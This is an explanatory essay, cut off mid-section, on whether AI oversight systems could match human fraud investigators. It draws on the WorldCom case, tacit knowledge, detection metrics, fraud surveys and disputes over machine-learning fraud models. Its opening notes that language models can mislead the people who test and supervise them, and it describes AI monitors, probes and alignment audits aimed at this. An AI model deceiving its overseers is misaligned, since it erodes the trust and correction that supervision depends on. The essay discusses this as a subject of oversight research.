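# Can AI oversight systems replicate the way investigators detect deception?

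## What the question asks and the terms needed to answer it

Deception detection is finding out whether someone is deliberately trying to make others believe something false. Auditors, fraud examiners and police officers do this in their jobs, and some say they sense that something is wrong before they can explain what. Companies use software for part of this work, mainly to search financial records. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a related problem, because a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and software agents, can mislead the people who test and supervise it. Developers use other AI systems to help watch for this. An alignment audit is an investigation of a model for hidden goals or behaviours that its developers did not intend. How far an AI overseer can match a good human investigator depends first on what the investigator does.

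### The WorldCom case

WorldCom was an American telephone company whose largest expense was line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data over other companies' networks. In 2001 and early 2002, its finance staff moved about $3.9 billion of these costs from expenses to asset accounts, as though the company had spent the money on building something. This raised profit in the short term because companies deduct an expense at once but spread the cost of an asset over many years. According to Time's *Cynthia Cooper*, a profile of the company's head of internal audit, the switch turned a 2001 loss of $662 million into a profit of $2.4 billion.

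A committee of the company's board later reconstructed how Cooper's department found this out. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) describes how the auditors had the evidence months earlier but did not pursue it. During a review of capital spending in late 2001, they received a chart in which head office accounted for $2.3 billion, about a third of the company's total. An audit manager asked by e-mail what kinds of projects these were. Nobody has established what answer came back, but most of the sum soon disappeared from the chart, and a footnote in the final audit report addressed the omission.

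In late May 2002 the department brought forward a follow-up audit. An employee attributed a discrepancy in the figures to "prepaid capacity", which ran at about $800 million a quarter, but said he did not understand it. David Myers, the controller, sent e-mails suggesting there was little to audit. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, told Cooper that the term meant line costs booked as assets, and asked her to delay the audit for some months. The auditors carried on, and one of them got into the journal system and quickly found the entries, which were very large and in round numbers. On 17 June Cooper and a colleague asked the woman who had booked one of the entries what it was for. She did not know and named two superiors. One, the director of general accounting, said he did not know either and sent the auditors to the other, Myers, who admitted he had no support for the entries.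 WorldCom disclosed the fraud eight days later.

A machine in Cooper's place would have had to take in a stray remark from an employee, pick out the odd entries, notice that people were avoiding a question, work out who stood to gain from a delay, keep asking, and decide when it had enough to go to the board. Searching the ledger was the easy task. Robert Pierson, an operations manager with no audit role, found the same entries within minutes of getting access, and a one-line rule listing huge round sums would have found them too. It was much harder to decide that the ledger needed searching and to keep going after the chief financial officer had supplied an explanation.

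It is difficult to say how much of that was intuition. Sullivan had recently screamed at Cooper over a different audit, and Cooper told Time that "when someone is hostile, my instinct is to find out why." Journal of Accountancy's *Common Question-Evasion Tactics* (2010) credits the discovery largely to Cooper's skill as an interviewer, particularly her ability to spot evasive answers at once. But Beresford and colleagues heard conflicting accounts of why the audit moved forward, and some of the possible reasons are ordinary, such as an article a colleague had sent round, unease left over from the 2001 audit, and a letter of inquiry from the stock-market regulator. The Journal of Accountancy also points out that people dodge questions because they are embarrassed not to know the answer or have misunderstood what the auditor wants. And WorldCom is famous because the suspicion turned out to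 be right, while people rarely write up audits in which an executive's hostility hid nothing.

### Tacit knowledge

The kind of skill that people attribute to Cooper is usually called tacit knowledge, meaning skill that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into rules. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and gave riding a bicycle as the first example. A cyclist coordinates a complicated pattern of muscular acts, and so in some sense knows how to perform each of them, but may have no idea, or a wrong idea, of how they keep the bicycle balanced. Polanyi's explanation is that the cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on the separate acts without attending to them. Attending to them directly spoils the performance, just as a batsman who looks at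 the bat misses the ball.

Polanyi thought that recognition works the same way. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. Doctors learn to recognise a disease by practising at the bedside under a teacher, because the textbook list of symptoms is useless without that practice. In one experiment that Polanyi cites, psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after some of the syllables. The subjects soon came to expect the shock at the right moments, but when asked which syllables came before it, they named the wrong ones.

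The idea, applied to investigators, consists of three claims that people tend to treat as one: that investigators have such a skill, that nobody can write it down, and that a machine cannot learn it from examples.

Investigators' own testimony cannot establish whether they can detect deception. Thomson Reuters' *Human judgment, AI speed*, a white paper from a company that sells investigation software, assumes that investigators draw on tacit knowledge of relationships and contexts. Perhaps they do, but people who guess correctly by luck cannot explain their judgments either, and a lucky guess may feel the same as tacit knowledge. The evidence has to come from measuring how often investigators are right, and there is reason to expect skill only where they regularly learn whether their judgments were correct.

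The claim that the skill cannot be written down is weaker than it sounds. Polanyi accepted that motion studies could identify some of the acts that make up a skill, though never the whole of it, and pointed out that people have the skill before anyone studies it. The sociologist Harry Collins held that the physics of cycling can be explained in principle, but that people cannot compute fast enough to use the rules while riding. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) contrasts his view with its own, that the obstacle is structural because if-then rules are discrete, while the quantities in a skill vary continuously and affect one another. That goes too far, since enough if-then rules can approximate a continuous relationship as closely as anyone likes, though no person could use the resulting list. On either account, the difficulty is with rules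 that people must write and follow.

A machine that learns from examples needs no such rules, so the third claim does not follow from the second. Programmers once had to spell out every step, so computers could not do work that nobody could spell out. *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) explains that machine learning avoids this limit because the program infers how inputs map to outputs. The subjects in the shock experiment learned in a similar way, since the shock labelled each syllable and they learned the pattern without being able to state it.

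*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested the second and third claims together, in maths tutoring. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and drawn up a three-step method for responding to a child's mistake. Cho and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o 320 real tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. People who had never tutored maths then wrote their own replies. On a ten-point scale, those without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts, those given the interview method scored 0.43 points below, and those given the model's guidance matched the experts. Guidance that the model wrote without seeing any conversations did no better than the interview method, so the model's advantage came from the examples.

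The result is less dramatic than the paper's title. GPT-4o also graded the replies, although its scores were checked against those of experienced tutors. The model's guidance led to more caring replies than guidance from the interview method, but the two did not reliably differ in usefulness to the pupil. The model's guidance listed acknowledging the child's effort and ending on encouragement as separate steps, which an expert could surely have described if prompted. Still, the result shows that what experts leave out of their own account can be recovered from what they do.

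Fraud is a harder case because undiscovered fraud is recorded as honest business, whereas a pupil's mistake is visible and the expert's reply is on record. This difficulty has little to do with tacitness. Rarity may be a further problem. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents during the staggered introduction of an AI assistant, found the largest gains on moderately rare problems, where the agents had little experience but the system still had enough data to learn from. Serious fraud may well be too rare to provide enough data. Polanyi also cautions that learning the parts of a skill is not enough, because the performer must also find the knack of coordinating them. A machine might match people on each task in the WorldCom case when tested separately and still fail to connect the employee's remark with the ledger.

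### Deception, error and the merely unusual

Deception is an intentional attempt to make another party believe something false. Intent separates it from error, and audit rules make the same distinction. Under *AS 2401*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of American public companies, a misstatement counts as fraud if the action behind it was intentional. But a ledger does not record intent. A confused bookkeeper could have made WorldCom's entries, and when Sullivan defended them to the audit committee as a way of matching costs to future revenue, some non-accountants in the room found the argument reasonable. The evidence of intent was the missing paperwork, the requests for delay, and Myers's admission that he had known the accounting was wrong.

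Concealment means the steps someone takes to keep an act from being noticed, such as forging documents or giving misleading explanations. Successful concealment makes the false figure look normal. WorldCom's real line costs were typically more than 50% of revenue, and the false entries were meant to keep the reported figure at about 42%, in line with earlier periods. Arthur Andersen, the company's outside auditor, took the absence of unusual movements as a sign that nothing needed closer scrutiny, although such steadiness was suspicious in an industry going through a slump. The fraud was visible as oddities in the individual journal entries, but WorldCom's staff repeatedly refused to give Andersen access to the ledger that contained them.

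So how unusual a record looks is not enough to tell whether it is false. Auditors use the term "red flag" for a sign that is associated with fraud but does not prove it. Examples include an unsupported, round-sum entry of $560 million and a finance chief who wants an audit postponed.

### Who looks for fraud

External auditors come from an independent firm and give an opinion on a company's published accounts. According to PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources*, they must obtain reasonable assurance, meaning a high level of assurance short of certainty, about whether error or fraud has materially misstated those accounts. This duty does not cover small thefts that leave the accounts substantially right. The company's management and board are primarily responsible for preventing and detecting fraud, according to IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025), which summarises a stricter international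 standard for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. *AICPA Auditing Board OKs New Standard Clarifying Auditors’ Role in Detecting Fraud* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the American Institute of CPAs approved a new standard on the same subject in August 2026.

Internal auditors check how well a company's operations and controls work, and are usually its employees. They have better access than outsiders but less independence. Cooper's department reported in most respects to Sullivan, who was directing the fraud, and until 2002 it generally stayed away from financial reporting. Fraud examiners typically arrive later, after an allegation or suspicion, and use documents and interviews to establish what happened and who did it.

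The machine detectors fall into four broad types. A supervised classifier learns from cases labelled as deceptive or honest. Anomaly detection flags cases that differ from the usual pattern and needs no labelled examples of fraud. A language model can also act as a judge, reading a document, a transcript or another model's output and returning a verdict or a score. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Auditors have no equivalent of the probe because they cannot directly observe a finance director's thoughts.

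### Measuring a detector

The same few measures serve for people and machines. Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 cases, of which 20 are deceptive, with these invented results:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are deceptive, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The hit rate is the share of deceptive cases that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags, here 98 of 980, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are deceptive, here 16 of 114, or 14%, so about six out of seven accusations would be wrong. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide when the base rate is this low, because this detector scores about 90% while one that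 never flagged anybody would score 98%.

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. With base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*,

precision = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If half the cases were deceptive, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 89%. A fraud examiner who sees only cases with a credible allegation may face a similar share of deceptive cases. Most of an external auditor's clients are honest, so the auditor faces a share much closer to the one in the table. The same method can therefore look excellent in fraud examination and useless in auditing.

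Many detectors give each case a score and let the user choose the threshold for an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The detector in the table gives only two scores, flagged and not flagged. It ranks a random pair correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and ties with probability 0.26. A tie counts as half, so its AUC is 0.85. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it stays at 0.85 whether the precision is 14% or 89%.

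## How concealed fraud comes to light

Nobody has a complete list of frauds, so researchers learn about detection mostly from collections of solved cases. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has published such collections since 1996. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases, from 143 countries and territories, of people enriching themselves by misusing their employer's money or property. About 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of assets, such as through false invoices, and only 6% involved false financial statements like WorldCom's.

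The data come from a survey. Between July and September 2025, ACFE asked certified examiners to describe the largest case that each had investigated since January 2024. It accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud, and 2,402 of the 10,276 responses were usable. According to the examiners, the frauds first came to light in these ways:

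| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| Document examination | 5% |
| Account reconciliation | 5% |
| Accident | 4% |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% |
| External audit | 2% |
| Surveillance | 2% |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% |
| Confession | 1% |
| Other | 5% |

The deliberate checks in the table (audits, reviews, reconciliations and monitoring) together uncovered 45% of cases, and tips uncovered almost as many. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%.

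In the United States and Canada, external audit was the first to detect only 2% of the frauds, although 74% of the victim organisations had external auditors check their financial statements. This is partly because small thefts fall outside these auditors' duty, and the median loss in the survey was $104,000.

Automated monitoring is also more common than one would guess from its 3%. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*, an article on the survey, reports that 49% of organisations proactively monitored their data. In a separate survey, ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), 82% of organisations used some form of data analysis against fraud. The software may miss most fraud, but it may also stop some schemes before they become anyone's largest case, and an examiner may credit internal audit with a fraud that an auditor found by following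 up an alert. Losses were 53% lower at organisations that monitored their data and 50% lower at those that carried out unannounced audits, but organisations with one good control tend to have others, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of either.

The median fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. Frauds detected through tips also had a median duration of 12 months, compared with 7 months for those detected through automated monitoring and 18 for those detected through external audit. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds that ended within six months and over $1.1 million for those that lasted more than five years.

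Perpetrators took steps to conceal the fraud in 89% of cases. They forged physical documents in 39% of cases, altered them in 33%, and made false journal entries, the method used at WorldCom, in only 9%. This may help explain why tips matter so much. If a manager forges an invoice from a nonexistent supplier, the payment can look ordinary in the ledger, but a warehouse worker who knows that no goods arrived can report that without having to spot the forgery.

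### Behavioural red flags

ACFE also gave the examiners a list of 20 behaviours and asked which the perpetrator had shown. At least one appeared in 84% of cases. The most common were living beyond one's means (39%), financial difficulties (29%) and an unusually close association with a supplier or customer (17%). Bullying or intimidation, which Cooper faced from WorldCom's finance chief, appeared in 11%.

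The examiners answered the survey after they had identified the culprit, and often after going through that person's finances and correspondence. A new car that colleagues thought nothing of can look suspicious once someone has traced the money that paid for it. The survey does not show how many of these signs anybody noticed, let alone found suspicious, while the fraud was going on, so the 84% should not be read as the share of these people a watchful manager could have caught.

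It also has no comparison group of honest employees, so its false-alarm rate can't be calculated. With 20 signs, that rate could be very high. Suppose that each sign appeared in just 4% of honest employees, independently of the others. Then 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%, of honest employees would show at least one sign. If one employee in 100 were committing fraud, only 1.5% of the people flagged for having at least one sign would be guilty, hardly better than the 1% from accusing people at random. Real signs cluster in the same people, which would lower the 56%, but two of the signs, money trouble and divorce, are surely more common than 4%, which would raise it.

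Particular signs may still help an auditor decide where to look, unlike the 84% figure. A close association with a supplier or customer appeared in 29% of the corruption cases, compared with 17% of all cases. An auditor who notices such an association with a supplier at least has a reason to check that supplier's invoices.

### Who exposes fraud at large companies

Most of ACFE's cases are thefts from an employer, whereas *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) covers frauds in which large American companies allegedly misled their investors. The researchers started from 2,171 lawsuits brought by shareholders between 1996 and 2004. They reasoned that American law firms sue almost automatically when a share price falls sharply, so few serious frauds would be missing. They then kept only companies with more than $750 million in assets and removed suits that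 looked frivolous, such as those courts had dismissed or companies had settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to identify whose actions first led to the fraud's exposure. Often this was not the person who became famous for exposing it. They credited the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, have reason to stay anonymous, so the researchers credited them with a case if bets against the company had risen far above their usual level shortly before the news broke.

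The companies themselves revealed 64 of the frauds, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders and individual employees exposed the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% |
| News media | 20 | 13% |
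| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% |
| Clients and competitors | 7 | 5% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% |

Employees again exposed the most cases, but only 12% of all 216, whereas employee tips exposed roughly a quarter of ACFE's. This is probably because fewer colleagues can see what senior managers do to the accounts, while many more outsiders have a reason to study a large listed company. Auditors and the SEC, which are legally responsible for policing company accounts, together exposed 26 cases, the same number as employees.

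Dyck and colleagues then tested what made a group more likely to expose a fraud. Employees and auditors were the only groups that relied mostly on private information from inside the company. Access to such information raised a group's chance of exposing a fraud by 15 percentage points. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, perhaps because people have more reason to search public information when a fraud is very large.

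Money also encouraged employees to report fraud. Under an American law, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in others. Most other employees had little to gain. Of the employees whose names became public after they exposed fraud, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

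Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out in some other way. After the reforms of 2002, which among other things gave independent directors the power to hire and dismiss the auditor, auditors' share of the frauds detected by outsiders rose from 6% to 24%. It is hard to tell which reform was responsible, because several rules changed at once and the number of cases is small. But auditors had access to the books throughout, so the increase suggests that something other than lack of access had been holding them back.

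### The frauds that nobody catches

Both studies describe only frauds that somebody caught. Their tables show what share of those frauds each method found, not how likely a given method is to find a fraud. Tips may rank first because they work well, or because frauds that no colleague notices tend to stay hidden. The 12-month median has the same weakness, since it leaves out schemes that are still running. It may also leave out frauds that a company quietly stops in their first weeks, if they never reach a courtroom or an examiner's list of large cases.

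Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, found a way to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor of both WorldCom and Enron, collapsed after the Enron scandal broke in late 2001. About a fifth of large American public companies had been its clients, and all of them had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reason to check these companies carefully, and journalists and short sellers were searching the same companies for frauds like Enron's. This worked as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that happens to treat otherwise similar groups differently.

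Let *p* be the share of companies committing fraud and *d* the chance that a fraud comes to light under normal scrutiny. Researchers can observe only the product *pd*, the share of companies with a known fraud. Among Andersen's former clients, closer scrutiny raised the chance of exposure to some higher value *D*, so the observed share there was *pD*. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown *p*:

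*pd* / *pD* = *d* / *D*.

If the scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposed every fraud, then *D* = 1 and the ratio equals *d*. If it missed some, *D* is below 1 and the ratio is higher than *d*, so the method understates how much fraud stays hidden.

The calculation also assumes that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies to begin with. Enron and WorldCom were both Andersen clients, but when Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups in 1998–2000 on eight measures, including known frauds and statistical scores for manipulated accounts, Andersen's clients were not reliably worse on any of them. The researchers then counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, among 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies.

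For frauds that auditors helped expose, the published results imply 7 cases among the former Andersen clients (2.0%) and 14 among the others (0.6%), a ratio of 0.29. For corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors, they imply 51 cases (14.4%) and 117 (4.9%), a ratio of 0.34. The ratio was 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for accounting cases that the SEC pursued. The researchers trust the two lower ratios most, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but is unlikely to discover, say, price fixing by a client. Their best estimate is that 33% of corporate fraud comes to light (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%).

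In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later became known. Dividing by 0.33 gives the main estimate, that about 10% of them commit securities fraud in any year. Dividing instead by 0.47, the ratio for that broader type of fraud, would give about 7%. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put the detected share at a quarter and the share of companies engaged in fraud at one in seven, so the exact figures depend a good deal on choices in the analysis.

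The researchers repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found no reliable difference between Andersen's former clients and the other group. This counts against the objection that Andersen's former clients might have been more prone to fraud in ways the comparison missed. It also counts against the possibility that the scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway.

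A harder objection is that the extra scrutiny may have inflated the count among former Andersen clients, making the hidden share look larger than it is. A nervous new auditor may insist on correcting accounts that another would have accepted, and lawyers may be quicker to sue a company that Andersen once audited. The researchers acknowledge that all their cases are alleged frauds, since companies settle before a court can rule on intent. It is therefore safer to conclude that a large part, possibly most, of serious misreporting goes undetected than to treat two-thirds as a firm minimum.

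Even so, this estimate rests on observed cases, while most of the totals people cite are guesses. The examiners in ACFE's 2026 survey believed that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year, while the median answer in ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud at US Public Companies* (2025) was 2.5% for a typical American public company. Both figures include undetected fraud, which the respondents had never seen.

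### Access and recognition

If tips are the largest single source of detections, and money and job security affect who speaks up, then much of detection depends on people who have access to the facts and are willing to report them, and perhaps less on an unusual ability to sense a lie. But somebody still has to recognise that a fact matters. WorldCom's auditors had the evidence for months before they pursued it.

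The figures for large companies support this reply up to a point. Analysts, short sellers and journalists exposed 63 of the 152 cases, mostly without inside access, while auditors, who had it, exposed only 16, so access alone is not enough. But some auditors who stayed silent may have recognised the fraud and feared losing the client, and the case counts don't distinguish them from auditors who missed it. The outsiders also didn't always rely on public information alone. Until 2000, analysts could talk privately with executives, and Dyck and colleagues concede that an employee may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists.

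Tips depend on recognition at two points. The employee has to notice that something is wrong, which may take no more than knowing how the job is normally done. Whoever receives the report then has to decide whether to act on it. When people reported inside their organisation without using a hotline or other formal channel, they most often went to their direct supervisor (32%), who may have no training in fraud and may be involved in it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, recommends making clear who handles a tip first and who passes it on to investigators. How well people sort tips is unknown, because ACFE's cases include only tips that led to a proven fraud, and so leave out accurate tips that managers ignored and false ones that took up investigators' time.

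The reply is right that recognition matters, but it does not show that recognition takes a special intuition. A short seller who compares a company's accounts with those of its industry is using a method that can largely be written down. Software could do some of this work. Its owner could give it access to every record, and it would have no job to lose by reporting what it found. It would still miss what the warehouse worker knows unless it could receive such reports, and the published cases contain no false tips, so it could not learn from them to tell true tips from false ones.

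## Machine learning on accounting records

Fraud-detection software usually works on either published accounts or ledgers. A company's published accounts contain a few dozen totals for each year, and the SEC has acted against enough companies over false accounts for a program to learn from past cases. A ledger contains thousands of individual entries from one company, and hardly anyone has labelled the false ones, so the program has to look for entries that differ from the rest.

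### Scoring companies from their published accounts

The F-score, which Patricia Dechow and three colleagues published in 2011, became the standard academic model for published accounts. Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, describes it as a logistic regression with seven variables. Models of this kind use inputs such as changes in sales, in inventories and in receivables (money that customers owe), and whether the company has issued shares or debt. Rising receivables can be a warning because a company that invents sales never collects the cash. Logistic regression multiplies each input *x* by a weight *b*, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

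*P*(fraud) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₇*x*₇)).

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the known outcomes most probable. These outcomes come from the SEC's Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases, which describe frauds the agency has acted on. A company's accounts for a given year count as fraudulent if a release covers them and as honest otherwise. The "honest" group therefore includes undetected frauds and some famous ones. Gow (2022) notes in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?* that it is unclear whether the SEC ever issued a release about Enron.

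In 2020, Yang Bao and colleagues proposed a more flexible model, whose results they summarised in *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. It uses 28 figures taken straight from the accounts, such as total assets, inventories, sales and net income, instead of ratios chosen by experts. The dataset they released covers 146,045 company-years, of which 964, or 0.7%, count as fraudulent.

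A program trained on all the companies' records could be right more than 99% of the time by calling every company honest. RUSBoost, the method Bao and colleagues used, avoids this through random undersampling. In each round of training, it fits a decision tree to the fraud cases and a small random sample of the honest ones. The tree sorts companies through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether inventories exceed a certain sum.

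The "Boost" in RUSBoost refers to boosting, which trains each new tree with more weight on the cases that earlier trees got wrong. In AdaBoost, which RUSBoost builds on, a tree with a weighted error rate of ε receives a weight of ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε) in the final vote. If ε is 0.2, the tree's weight is 0.69. The program then doubles the weight of the cases that the tree got wrong and halves the weight of the others, so those it got wrong go from 20% of the total weight to 50% in the next round. Bao and colleagues combined 3,000 trees in this way. The program ranks companies by their scores in the combined vote.

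The researchers trained the first model on the years up to 2001 and used it to rank companies in 2003. They then moved both dates forward a year at a time until they were ranking companies in 2008. The two-year gap allowed time for frauds to be discovered. Since no regulator could investigate every suspicious company, the researchers looked mainly at the top 1% of each year's list, about 60 companies.

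| Method | AUC | NDCG@k |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on 14 financial ratios | 0.672 | 0.028 |
| Support vector machine, an older machine-learning method | 0.626 | 0.020 |
| RUSBoost on 28 raw figures | 0.725 | 0.049 |

NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) measures how well a ranking places frauds near the top of its first *k* positions. A fraud at rank *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, which is 1 point in first place and about 0.17 in sixtieth. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1.

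RUSBoost found 16 frauds in the top 1% over the six years, compared with 9 for logistic regression. That looked like a large improvement, although about 340 of the roughly 356 companies it flagged were not known frauds.

### The dispute over RUSBoost

Many frauds last several years. If a company's early fraud years are in the training data and its later ones are in the test data, a flexible model may learn to recognise the company rather than signs of fraud. Bao and colleagues wrote that they had prevented this by relabelling such a company's fraud years in the training data as non-fraudulent.

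Walker found that in 17 of the 413 fraud cases, a year was missing from the middle of the fraud because the database lacked a figure such as debt issuance. The researchers had given the years before and after the gap different case numbers, so the program treated them as two separate frauds and left the earlier years labelled as fraudulent. Delphi, a maker of car parts, for example, appeared as one fraud in the training data and as another in the test data. These 17 cases accounted for 10 of the model's 16 hits. When Walker restored the original case numbers and ran the researchers' program, it found 9 frauds with a precision of 2.5%, slightly below the 2.6% that the original paper had reported for logistic regression.

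Bao, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”*, maintained that their conclusions still held and argued that Walker should have retuned the number of trees after changing the training data. When they did so, the model found 10 frauds. Walker (2021), in *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, answered that finding one more fraud changed little and that Bao's team had not explained the double numbering. On NDCG@k, which Bao's team had called the more useful measure for regulators, logistic regression now led, 0.0273 to 0.0237.

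The Journal of Accounting Research, which had published the original paper, printed a correction in August 2022. Klein (2023), in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*, quotes the correction's admission that about 10% of the frauds spanning both periods had kept their labels, "which in turn helped model performance." The correction called this a coding error. In *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article*, Walker objected that the program was sound and the dataset was at fault, and asked for a misconduct inquiry. The journal closed its inquiry in 2023 without finding misconduct. Gow had argued for some form of retraction because readers could easily miss that the correction had overturned the paper's main result.

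The AUC barely changed, at 0.723, so RUSBoost is still better than logistic regression at ranking a random fraud above a random honest company. But AUC gives as much weight to the order of companies in the middle of the list, which nobody would investigate, as to the order at the top. Near the top, RUSBoost's advantage has largely disappeared. It still found 10 frauds to the older model's 8, but its NDCG@k was worse, presumably because it ranked the frauds it found lower.

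Even the corrected test may overstate how well the program would have performed. Walker (2021), in *Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection*, found that the SEC's releases came out about four years after the accounts they concerned, so a program running at the time would not have had data on all the outcomes that a test with a two-year gap includes. With a four-year gap, the original 16 hits fell to 8, and restoring the case numbers reduced them to 4.

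Walker then compared nine models over 20 test years, from 1993 to 2012, with a four-year gap for every model that needed retraining. This table shows how many known frauds four of them placed near the top of their lists:

| Model | Frauds in the top 1% | Frauds in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (a newer boosting method) on a large set of financial ratios | 27 | 190 |
| F-score | 27 | 180 |
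| RUSBoost on 28 raw figures | 16 | 184 |
| Sales growth over the previous four years | 14 | 175 |

XGBoost and the F-score each flagged 773 company-years in the top 1%, with a precision of 3.5%, about three times the base rate of 1.1%. Even so, 746 of each method's flags were on companies with no known fraud, and each list contained only about 3% of the known frauds. The F-score may have had an advantage, because Dechow's team had estimated its weights on data from many of the same years. In the second decade, the F-score found 6 frauds and XGBoost found 10. In the top 10%, ranking companies by sales growth alone did almost as well as XGBoost with 3,000 trees.

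The short seller Carson Block has complained publicly that statistical screens for accounting fraud produce many false positives. His job is to find fraudulent companies, so he would have good reason to use a screen if it saved him much work.

### Rare fraud and misleading scores

Researchers call this problem class imbalance: one class greatly outnumbers the other. It makes training harder and makes it easy to report a good score for a poor detector. Some earlier studies tested their models on matched samples, with one honest company for each fraudulent one. A detector with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% looks good on such a sample, but at the 0.7% base rate in Bao's data, its precision is only about 5%.

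In *Borderline Cases*, Sabovcikova and Werner (2025) argue that accounting research often ignores how rare fraud cases are in the data and uses unsuitable measures. They tested six ways of changing the mix of training cases for a logistic regression, using 90,006 company-years from the United States with a fraud rate below 1%. The best was Borderline-SMOTE, which creates artificial fraud cases by blending real ones, focusing on those that closely resemble honest cases. With it, the model caught 77.3% of the frauds. Its area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly its precision averaged over all hit rates, was 0.71, compared with less than 0.01 for guessing.

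This score is hard to reconcile with Walker's 3.5%. Resampling could plausibly fix poor training, but it cannot add information missing from the accounts. It can also mislead if researchers create the artificial cases before separating the training data from the test data, because near-copies of the test frauds then end up in training, much as Delphi did. A score so far above the others needs to be repeated on data from later years, with fraud at its natural rate, before an auditor relies on it.

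Evidence from China is less encouraging. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* (2025) compared nine machine-learning models with logistic regression on 48,746 company-years of listed Chinese firms from 2007 to 2022. Some of the newer models had a better AUC, but logistic regression often caught a larger share of the frauds, which agrees with what remains of the RUSBoost result. None had a precision above 10%, so most flags were wrong. That figure is oddly low, because the data included 6,790 frauds, or 14% of all company-years. Flagging companies at random would give a precision of about 14% if the test data had the same mix. Presumably fraud was much rarer in the test data, so the precision figure doesn't show how much the models improved on chance.

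### Language models reading company filings

Accounting totals leave out most of what a company tells its investors. A language model can also read management's explanation of why profits rose. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when such an explanation misleads, using filings from 84 SEC enforcement cases. The main test used 294 passages from filings, all of them misleading, and each model had to decide whether a passage created a misleading impression.

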